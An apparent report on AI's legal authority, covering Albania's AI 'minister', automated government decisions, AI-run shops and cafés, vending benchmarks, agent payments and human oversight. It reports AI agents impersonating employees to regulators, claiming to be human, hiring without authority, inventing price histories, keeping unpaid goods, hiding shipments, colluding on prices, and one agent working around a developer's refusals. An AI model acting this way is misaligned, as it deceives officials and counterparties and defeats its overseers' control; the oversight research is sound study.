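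When journalists asked whether Diella's appointment violated the constitution, President Bajram Begaj stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. The decree appointing the cabinet didn't list Diella among the 16 members, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Instead, it made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government.

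Rama is therefore responsible for Diella. The Albanian Government's website calls Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but a title on a website doesn't give it a vote in the cabinet or the power to issue orders.

On 18 September Rama played parliament a video of the avatar that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme then passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted. A fifth of the members, or 28, can ask the Constitutional Court to rule on a government measure, and the main opposition coalition had won 50 seats. But the decree would be hard to challenge because it gives the responsibility to a human being.

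### What Diella has done since

By September 2025, Diella had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 sealed documents by November 2026. In the latest version, citizens can describe what they need in ordinary language, and Diella finds the right service and helps them through the steps until the document is ready. Like a company's electronic seal, Diella's seal doesn't show that Diella decided anything.

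On 17 November Rama presented a new system for buying goods and services centrally for state institutions. According to *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), the system will use AI to analyse risks and prepare paperwork, and firms will no longer have to collect documents for their bids because Diella will manage a virtual file on each of them. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

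All of this is preparation, but it could still affect who wins. If Diella's file on a builder wrongly shows an unpaid tax bill, officials may reject the bid without checking further. In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

The actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, alleging that officials unlawfully used her face and voice for Diella (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government denies misusing her likeness. Separately, prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, though the contract for Diella isn't among the tenders they are investigating. Even if an AI can't take bribes, it offers little protection against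 corruption when the people who maintain it can be bribed.

### A mayor who would obey a chatbot

Victor Miller, a librarian in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor in 2024 on a promise to let a chatbot named VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) govern. Miller would attend ceremonies, while VIC would make political decisions and sign or veto legislation, according to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*.

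Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector, which "necessitates being a real person" (Fortune, 2024). Laramie County announced in its statement *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* that the ballot would carry Miller's own name and that no AI was running. Miller won 327 of 11,036 votes and came fourth of six, GZERO Media reported.

In 2026 Miller tried to enter the Republican primary for the US Senate, again promising to give his place to VIC. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) reports that he applied under his first name only. Gray's office rejected the application and asked Miller to confirm that he was a qualified elector and not a bot. *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (Wyoming Secretary of State, 2026) reports that a federal court refused on 29 May to issue an emergency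 order against that decision.

Wyoming officials applied rules about who may be a candidate and what name goes on the ballot. If Miller had been elected mayor, those rules wouldn't have stopped him from following VIC's output on every veto, because he would have held the office and signed the vetoes himself.

American law requires the official who rules on certain disputes to consider the evidence, but this rule is hard to enforce. In a 1936 case about charges at a livestock market, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". In 1941, in a later stage of the same litigation, it held that courts should not question the official about how he had studied the record or what he had discussed with his staff. A mayor who had promised voters to obey a chatbot would be unusually easy to catch, because nobody would need to question him. But the 1936 rule applies only to proceedings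 that resemble a trial, such as a hearing to revoke a bar's licence, so it wouldn't cover a mayor's veto.

### When the minister's decision comes from a computer

British ministers are responsible for millions of decisions that they never see. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), courts have generally treated the act of an authorised civil servant as the minister's own. That principle covered only people, so Parliament extended it to machines by statute. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions that belong to the secretary of state, provided an officer is responsible for its operation. The officer needn't look at the claim. The Finance Act 2020 made a similar rule for many tax notices and assessments, and backdated it.

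British courts still require ministers to make some decisions personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed the order that detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the order was invalid because the legislation required the secretary of state to make the decision himself, and he hadn't considered the case. A decision by a computer would have been invalid for the same reason. But in 2023 Parliament retrospectively allowed junior ministers to make these orders, so legislators can remove the requirement for a personal decision even when someone's liberty is at stake.

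Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats each result as the minister's own. Where a provision like this applies, a decision does not require the mental process that the judges looked for in *Pintarich*. If the program malfunctions, one section of the Act lets the minister substitute a decision that is better for the applicant, but not a worse one.

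The program must operate "under the Minister's control". That is easy to show for software that checks a passport number and a fee, but it would be harder for a language model whose answers nobody can fully predict. An applicant might argue that such a model's refusal was not the minister's decision.

Treating a computer's output as a minister's decision doesn't make the decision lawful. In its robodebt scheme, the Australian government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. It had no legal basis for this method, which often gave the wrong result for people with irregular work. The government demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before it abandoned the method, and later had to repay what it had collected.

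### Where Germany stops

Germany's general rule is stricter. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, such as examiners have when they grade an essay.

Tax is the main field for automation. Given someone's income and deductions, the law fixes the amount due, so a computer can calculate it and send the assessment. A taxpayer who thinks the case needs human attention can explain why in a special box on the return, which takes the return out of the automatic process. By contrast, when a statute provides that an authority "may" close a dangerous restaurant, an official has to decide by weighing the risk to diners against the owner's livelihood.

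In 2017 the restriction was a sensible way to separate what computers could do from what they couldn't. Language models can now write a plausible comparison of the diners' interests with the owner's, so the restriction increasingly reflects a choice about who should exercise discretion. The German parliament can change that choice by amending section 35a, which is an ordinary statute, or by passing a more specific statute that departs from it.

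Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, allows one official, several officials or an automated process to make a decision, with no general exception for decisions that involve discretion. Canada's directive sorts automated federal decisions into four levels by their likely effects and requires a human to make the final decision at the top two.

### A score can be a decision

A human signature at the end of an automated process doesn't always satisfy EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, when the person explicitly consents, or when a national or EU law permits the decision and protects the person's rights. A tax authority can usually rely on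 the third exception.

In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how far the prohibition reaches. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, claimed it hadn't made a decision.

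The same reasoning would apply to a government office. Suppose a welfare department buys fraud scores from a contractor and stops payments to nearly everyone who scores above 80. Even if an official signs each letter, the score is probably the decision, so the department needs a law that permits decisions made this way and protects claimants.

However, Article 22 protects only human beings. Most bidders for large public contracts are companies, so a construction company that lost one because of an AI's ranking couldn't rely on it. The EU's AI Act may not fill the gap, because its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as welfare, policing and the courts but doesn't mention public tenders. Even for the listed uses, the Act requires only that people be able to oversee the system, not that they approve each output, and that duty won't apply until December 2027. This differs from DW's description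 of the Act, in which systems like Diella are classified as high-risk and a human signs off on every algorithm that influences public administration.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but relaxed it in 2025. The new rule allows most automated decisions about people if those people can contest the result and have a human review it. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated only if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

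### Judges and arbitrators

Courts have automated cases that nobody contests. In Germany, a creditor can apply for a payment order for an unpaid bill, and a court's computer can issue it without anyone checking whether the debt exists. Under the code of civil procedure, the order needs the court's seal but no signature. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the dispute can go to a judge. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can obtain an order that bailiffs will enforce. An AI-run company could send out thousands of doubtful bills and use this procedure against people who ignore their post, though it would be committing fraud if it knew the debts were false.

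English law provides for something similar in criminal cases. Under a 2022 statute, people charged with certain minor offences that don't carry a prison sentence could plead guilty online and agree to an automatic conviction with a fixed fine. The defendant's choice would replace a judge's decision, and no magistrate would see the case. Defendants could still choose to go to court instead.

Human judges still decide contested cases. China uses AI in its courts more than most countries, but its Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. French law forbids any court decision that assesses someone's behaviour on the basis of automated personality profiling. Estonia's justice ministry denied widespread reports that it was building a robot judge for small claims.

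These rules leave a lot of room for AI to help prepare decisions. Kolt notes that some American federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions. He also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who has argued that people should in principle accept software as a judge if its opinions regularly beat those of human judges in writing competitions. Winning would be good evidence of skill at writing opinions, but it wouldn't settle who could remove the judge for misconduct, and constitutions treat being removable as part of a judge's job.

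Arbitration is more open to machines, because the parties choose who decides. An arbitrator's award is binding, and more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce awards from abroad. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that need no oral hearing. The AI analyses the documents and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the award.

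French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person, while the US Federal Arbitration Act has no explicit requirement of this kind. Two American companies could try to appoint an AI as arbitrator with no human involved, although a judge might refuse to treat its decision as an award. They could avoid that risk with an ordinary contract under which a program's output sets the price or the compensation, much as Bayern's operating agreement lets a program's output determine a company's decisions. If the loser didn't pay, the winner would sue for breach of contract. Businesses could give an AI a good deal of power over their disputes this way without any change in the law.

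### Who writes the law and who passes it

A bill becomes law because legislators vote for it, and who wrote it makes no legal difference. This is why Porto Alegre's ordinance on water meters was valid even though the councillors didn't know that ChatGPT had drafted it. Other governments want to use AI drafting openly. Kolt reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to write national laws and that the US Department of Transportation plans something similar for its regulations. The Emirates also announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet, but only as an advisory member.

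American regulations normally have to go through more steps than a bill's wording does. The department must publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its final choice, and a court can strike the regulation down if the explanation is poor. An AI could draft the proposal, sort the comments and write the replies. An official with authority would still have to issue the regulation, but might approve it without reading it closely enough to make a real decision.

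Publication requirements also slow rulemaking. Kolt worries that AI systems could produce rules faster than people can learn about them, or rules that change continuously with circumstances. In Albania, for example, a law has no force until it appears in the official journal. A body with statutory power to issue regulations also may not delegate that power to another body. A government that wanted Diella to write binding rules on its own would first have to change the constitution.

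### Arrests, strikes and nuclear weapons

An English police officer who arrests someone without a warrant needs reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and the House of Lords held in 1996 that the officer must personally hold that suspicion. A superior's order to make the arrest isn't enough. But the officer can rely on information from someone else, and in 2001 the Court of Appeal accepted an entry on the police's national computer as sufficient grounds. An AI that flags a suspect could therefore supply the grounds for an arrest, but the officer would still have to form the suspicion. An officer who read the alert and reasonably believed it would be acting lawfully.

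Under the US Constitution, a warrant requires sworn evidence and, according to the Supreme Court, a neutral person who can judge whether that evidence is strong enough. That person need not be a lawyer. In 1972 the court allowed clerks in Tampa, Florida, to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. The judges were comparing clerks with magistrates and had no reason to consider a machine, though someone who wanted software to issue warrants might still cite the case. When police in the EU use a remote facial recognition system to identify someone, the AI Act will normally require two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, once the Act's high-risk rules apply.

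No treaty requires a human to authorise every military strike, though the laws of war place duties on the people who plan an attack, such as checking that the target is military. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each target. For example, the US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically once the crew has switched it to that mode, because the missile may be only seconds away. The commander decides when and where to use the gun, which then selects the targets.

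In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Congress declared as national policy in its defence legislation for 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

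These are statements of policy, and departing from them carries no penalty. A 2023 bill that would have denied federal money to any system able to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control did not become law. The defence legislation also deals more with how people carry out the president's order than with how the president decides to give it. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review had gone further, promising to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. In an attack, the president might have only a few minutes to decide and no time to check whether a computer's warning was right.

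## What AI agents have done so far with money, contracts and companies

The law already lets software make most of a company's everyday contracts and payments, so an AI's power in practice depends partly on how well it can run a business. An AI may lack the competence to do the work, or the legal standing to own or owe anything itself. It may also need a human or a company to put their name on the lease, the bank account and the payroll. Experiments since 2025 have mostly tested competence, but they also show whose names were on the documents.

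### A shop in the office lunchroom

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, working with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. The AI, named Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In its first report on the experiment, *Project Vend*, Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius" to run vending machines.

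Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes how Claudius became a much better shopkeeper. It now ran on newer models, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business rarely made a weekly loss any more, and it opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

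Some of the remaining mistakes were legal. Claudius and Cash were ready to fix a price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote on the AI boss's name, then announced that a man called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the experiment refused to recognise this, which made it a failed declaration in Searle's terms.

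People stocked Claudius's shelves and also checked every purchase, because Anthropic had deliberately given it no way to pay. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made the business decisions, and Andon Labs staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee.

Later agents seem harder to fool. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent requests to an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. One journalist forged a letter on a hotel's letterhead, including the names of senior staff, and Vendo rejected it. But Vendo also lost track of orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before it was due.

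### Who owns Andon Market?

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff.

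Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing *Business Insider*, reports that the founders of Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market. The lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. That is nearly three times Luna's whole budget, so a landlord would have wanted a tenant with other money behind it. A podcast episode from September, *World's first AI store manager*, wrongly credits Luna with signing the lease, and the shop's website wrongly calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title "Owner".

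Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna's card must draw on a company account, almost certainly Andon Labs's, and a human must have passed the bank's identity check to open that account. If the shop ever makes a profit, Luna will have no legal claim to it.

Luna's first dismissal shows how Luna and humans divide the work. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It only gave the employee warnings and arranged training. In August, people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

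A reporter for SFGate complained that Luna needs humans to "rubber stamp" its decisions. In this case the humans did more, because they noticed the problem and raised the question. Aghion and Tirole would say that the humans had all the formal authority over the dismissal and most of the real authority. Luna probably has more real authority over prices and stock, since nobody at Andon Labs seems to want to make those decisions.

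Luna hasn't chosen well. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and the shop's sales were far below the cost of running the AI. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager". The shop was still open in November, when Quinn described it.

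### A café with permits

Andon Labs tested an agent on more official paperwork at its café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026. The agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating. It also advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection.

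This is good evidence that an AI can get through several official procedures in a wealthy country. But Mona didn't do it in its own name. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Andon Labs signed the lease, and Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website names a Swedish company, Vectorview AB, as the operator.

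| Legal act | What the AI did | Who was legally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Lease the San Francisco shop | Nothing | Andon Labs |
| Employ the shop's staff | Chose them | Andon Labs |
| Dismiss an employee | Recommended it when asked | Andon Labs |
| Lease the Stockholm café | Nothing | Andon Labs |
| Supply the café with electricity and internet | Arranged the contracts | Probably Vectorview AB |
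| Obtain the café's permits | Handled the applications | Probably Vectorview AB |

The impersonation is more worrying than the business mistakes, because the two employees had not agreed to the use of their names and an official who received the emails had no obvious reason to doubt that a person had written them.

Mona also made poor purchases. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the start-up's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison objects to the burden such experiments place on outsiders. By early May the café had taken in more than $5,700, but Daily Sabah reports that less than $5,000 of its original budget was left.

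### A simulated year

A single shop is limited evidence of how well an AI can run a business, because a bad location or a dull product can make a human owner fail too. Simulations let researchers test many models on the same business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a year. According to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds.

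Scores have risen quickly since Andon Labs released this version of the test in November 2025, when the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results as of 24 September 2026. The last column compares them with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could make.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
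|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The best score nearly tripled in ten months, but newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5, for example, earned less than Opus 5. If the best score kept growing at the same rate, a model would reach the human estimate in late 2027.

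However, the simulation may overstate how well the models would do in a real business, because no one in it can report them to the police. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In an earlier contest, three models with competing machines began coordinating their prices by email, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), though GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Price fixing is a crime in the United States. A real company that behaved like these models might earn more for a while and then lose those earnings in court.

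Results from real markets are much weaker. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent businesses and try to sell to actual customers. By early December 2026, eight of these businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. Most new businesses start slowly, so these figures are weak evidence of what the AIs will earn later. They do show that setting up a business online is now far easier for an AI than finding customers.

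### Wallets in someone's care

The best-known AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey put on social media in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency based on the bot's jokes, and fans sent some of it to the bot's wallet, which Ayrey managed. The cryptocurrency's price rose so much that people called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. Ayrey has since set up a non-profit foundation to take care of the bot until governments recognise AIs as legal persons.

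An agent that can spend from a wallet creates a new way to steal, because anyone who can control the agent can move its money. In March 2025 an intruder got into the control panel that people used to run AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and made the agent send away ether worth about $106,000.

AIs can also use their owners' money to hire people. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents book people for in-person errands. A reporter for *Wired* who signed up found mostly publicity work for AI start-ups. This is weak evidence that AIs hire people for their own purposes, because people at those start-ups had decided what the work was for. Luna and Mona are better examples, since each decided which workers its business needed.

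### Recording who said yes

Banks and shops need a way to tell whether an agent's payment is one its user wanted. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. The protocol uses signed digital records, called mandates, for this purpose. A mandate could record, for example, that a baker wants her agent to buy flour overnight if the price drops below $40 a sack.

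1. She signs an intent mandate that states what the agent may buy, the highest price and when the permission ends.
2. The agent finds flour at $38, and the seller signs a record of the exact goods and price.
3. A payment mandate tells her bank that an agent was involved and that she was not present.

If the customer later disputes the payment, the bank can compare the purchase with what she signed. When she is present for the purchase, she signs the final basket herself. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a simpler safeguard the same month, a payment token that works with only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

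Both systems are designed for agents that act on behalf of a user. They can prove that the user gave permission, but not that she made the decision. If the baker signs a mandate to buy "whatever stock will sell", all the agent's purchases over the next month may be properly authorised even though she chose none of them.

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets agents pay websites in digital currency. The website replies to an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a transfer, and the website delivers the goods or data. The signature proves that the sender controlled the wallet, but not who the sender was or whether a human had agreed. x402 would therefore suit one of Bayern's memberless companies much better than Google's protocol would.

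### Which limits are shrinking

AI agents are improving fastest in competence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of everyday computer tasks, up from 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes a task instead of 75. OpenAI also demonstrated the model filling in an American income tax return. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on office tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do, none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

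None of these cases changed an AI's legal standing. Luna cannot own the shop in San Francisco, just as Claudius could not own the fridge, and better models won't change that. GPT-6 Astra can complete every line of a tax return, but the taxpayer has to sign it under penalty of perjury.

AI agents now need far fewer human approvals, but they still depend on a human to lend a name. In 2025 a person had to check each of Claudius's purchases. By 2026 Luna had its own card and could buy stock without asking, though someone still had to sign the lease and employ the staff.

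It may also become easier for an AI to find someone who will give it control of a company. In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering Pion, an agent that business owners can put in charge of a whole company, with access to email, a phone and banking. It is an early version with a waiting list. The people on the list already have companies, bank accounts and staff, so an AI that takes over from them will not need to form a company or open an account.

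## Do human signatories and identity checks work as safeguards?

Requiring a human signatory restrains an AI only if that person reads the documents or someone else checks who controls the company. Both safeguards predate AI agents and have failed on a large scale when only people were involved.

### Ten thousand signatures a month

In nearly half of American states, a lender normally has to go to court to take a borrower's house. It supports its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who knows the loan records. When millions of borrowers fell behind after 2007, mortgage companies needed these statements in bulk. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. At that rate, he had about a minute for each, even if he did nothing else in an eight-hour day. He hadn't checked the records, and the notaries who certified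 his signature hadn't watched him sign. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing".

The practice was common across the industry. Workers at DocX, a firm that prepared mortgage documents, signed other people's names on more than a million of them, and its founder went to prison. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was help for borrowers, such as smaller debts. People who had already lost their homes got around $1,500 each. The servicers also promised that anyone who signed an affidavit would review the evidence first, as signers were already supposed to do.

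Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, so a careful employee would often have signed the same statement. But nobody could tell which cases were the exceptions, and judges kept accepting the documents because most borrowers never contested them. The practice came to light largely because a volunteer lawyer in Maine, defending a woman against foreclosure by GMAC, questioned the signatory under oath. GMAC soon suspended evictions in 23 states. The signature requirement had some effect once someone with a reason to look for mistakes could question the person who signed.

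Doctors can sign even faster. American health insurers employ them to refuse claims on medical grounds, and many states require them to review the patient's file first. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had built a system that let its doctors refuse claims without opening the file. Over two months in 2022 they used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

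The software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match a list for the diagnosis, and a doctor then approved the refusals in batches, so the software didn't have to outwit anyone. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. According to The Hospitalist, patients who sued in California argue that state rules entitle them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. ProPublica later reported that members of Congress had written to Cigna that about 80 per cent of its refusals of prior authorisation, a different group, were eventually overturned. That rate may not apply to the 300,000 claims, but a doctor who hasn't opened the files can't know which refusals are sound.

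At both companies the signatories kept the formal authority to say no, while whoever designed the process had most of the real authority.

### Testing the reviewers

Legislators nevertheless rely heavily on human reviewers. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen stress that officials are free to disagree with the machine, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that adding a token human is enough to escape a restriction on solely automated decisions. He also argues that none of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely.

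In Green's view, the larger problem is that people are bad at overseeing software. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges overruled their software more readily, but often to detain people it had recommended for release. Green concludes that human oversight can make matters worse by reassuring the public and letting agencies and their suppliers blame a junior official for the software's errors.

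Most of the software in Green's evidence was fairly simple, but newer experiments support much of the argument. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes one in which about 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany decided whom to hire or lend to. Some got advice from an AI designed to be fair, others from a biased one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases. That isn't rubber-stamping, but participants were no more likely to reject the advice when it was biased.

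People can also copy an AI's bias more directly. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships signalled their race (HRD, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants without AI advice chose candidates of different races at equal rates, but those with a biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time.

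How often people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A director checking an AI's draft lease might likewise notice the wrong rent but miss a clause whose effect depends on property law.

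Offering the most accurate tenth of participants a bonus made no difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Participants who distrusted AI did better than those who liked it. When participants had to correct the figures they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. Still, a law that made officials justify every disagreement with an AI would probably make them disagree less often.

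Hiring experts may not solve the problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that AI recommendations lowered the evidence people wanted before acting, as much for experts as for novices, although expertise did make people better at telling good cases from bad ones.

The experiment closest to running an AI company involved software developers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an AI coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

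Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. But the difference between the testers and the automated check is very large. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

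Reports from ordinary users also suggest that people tire of approving things. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported file problems involving AI agents. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than trust. Refusing doesn't always stop an agent either. One developer interviewed for that study turned down several requests, and the agent carried on using a different method.

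The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is difficult to prove this bias influenced a decision. In hiring, for example, there may be no agreed fair result to compare with the overseer's choice.

### Reviews that caught the mistake

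People do sometimes overrule a machine for good reasons. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which ones to investigate. A fault gave the software wrong data for some cases, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had information besides the score. Green mentions this as an exception to the general pattern.

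Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Part of the gap must exist because most single commands are harmless. But a plan is also easier to judge, because users see it before the work starts and it describes what the agent intends to do. A director might therefore restrain an AI more by reviewing its strategy once a week than by approving forty purchases a day.

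The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so better design can help, though perhaps not by much. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

Green wants institutions to stop depending on individual reviewers. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that people can really oversee it, and then win public approval. Regulators could ask for similar evidence about the director of an AI-run company. They could add a few bad contracts to the ones she reviews and count how many she signs. Airport security staff are already tested this way, with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

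### Knowing the customer

An identity check is easier than a signatory's review. The checker only has to connect a company to a human whom a court or the police can find, and doesn't need to understand a lease. Officials call this person the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, even through a chain of other companies.

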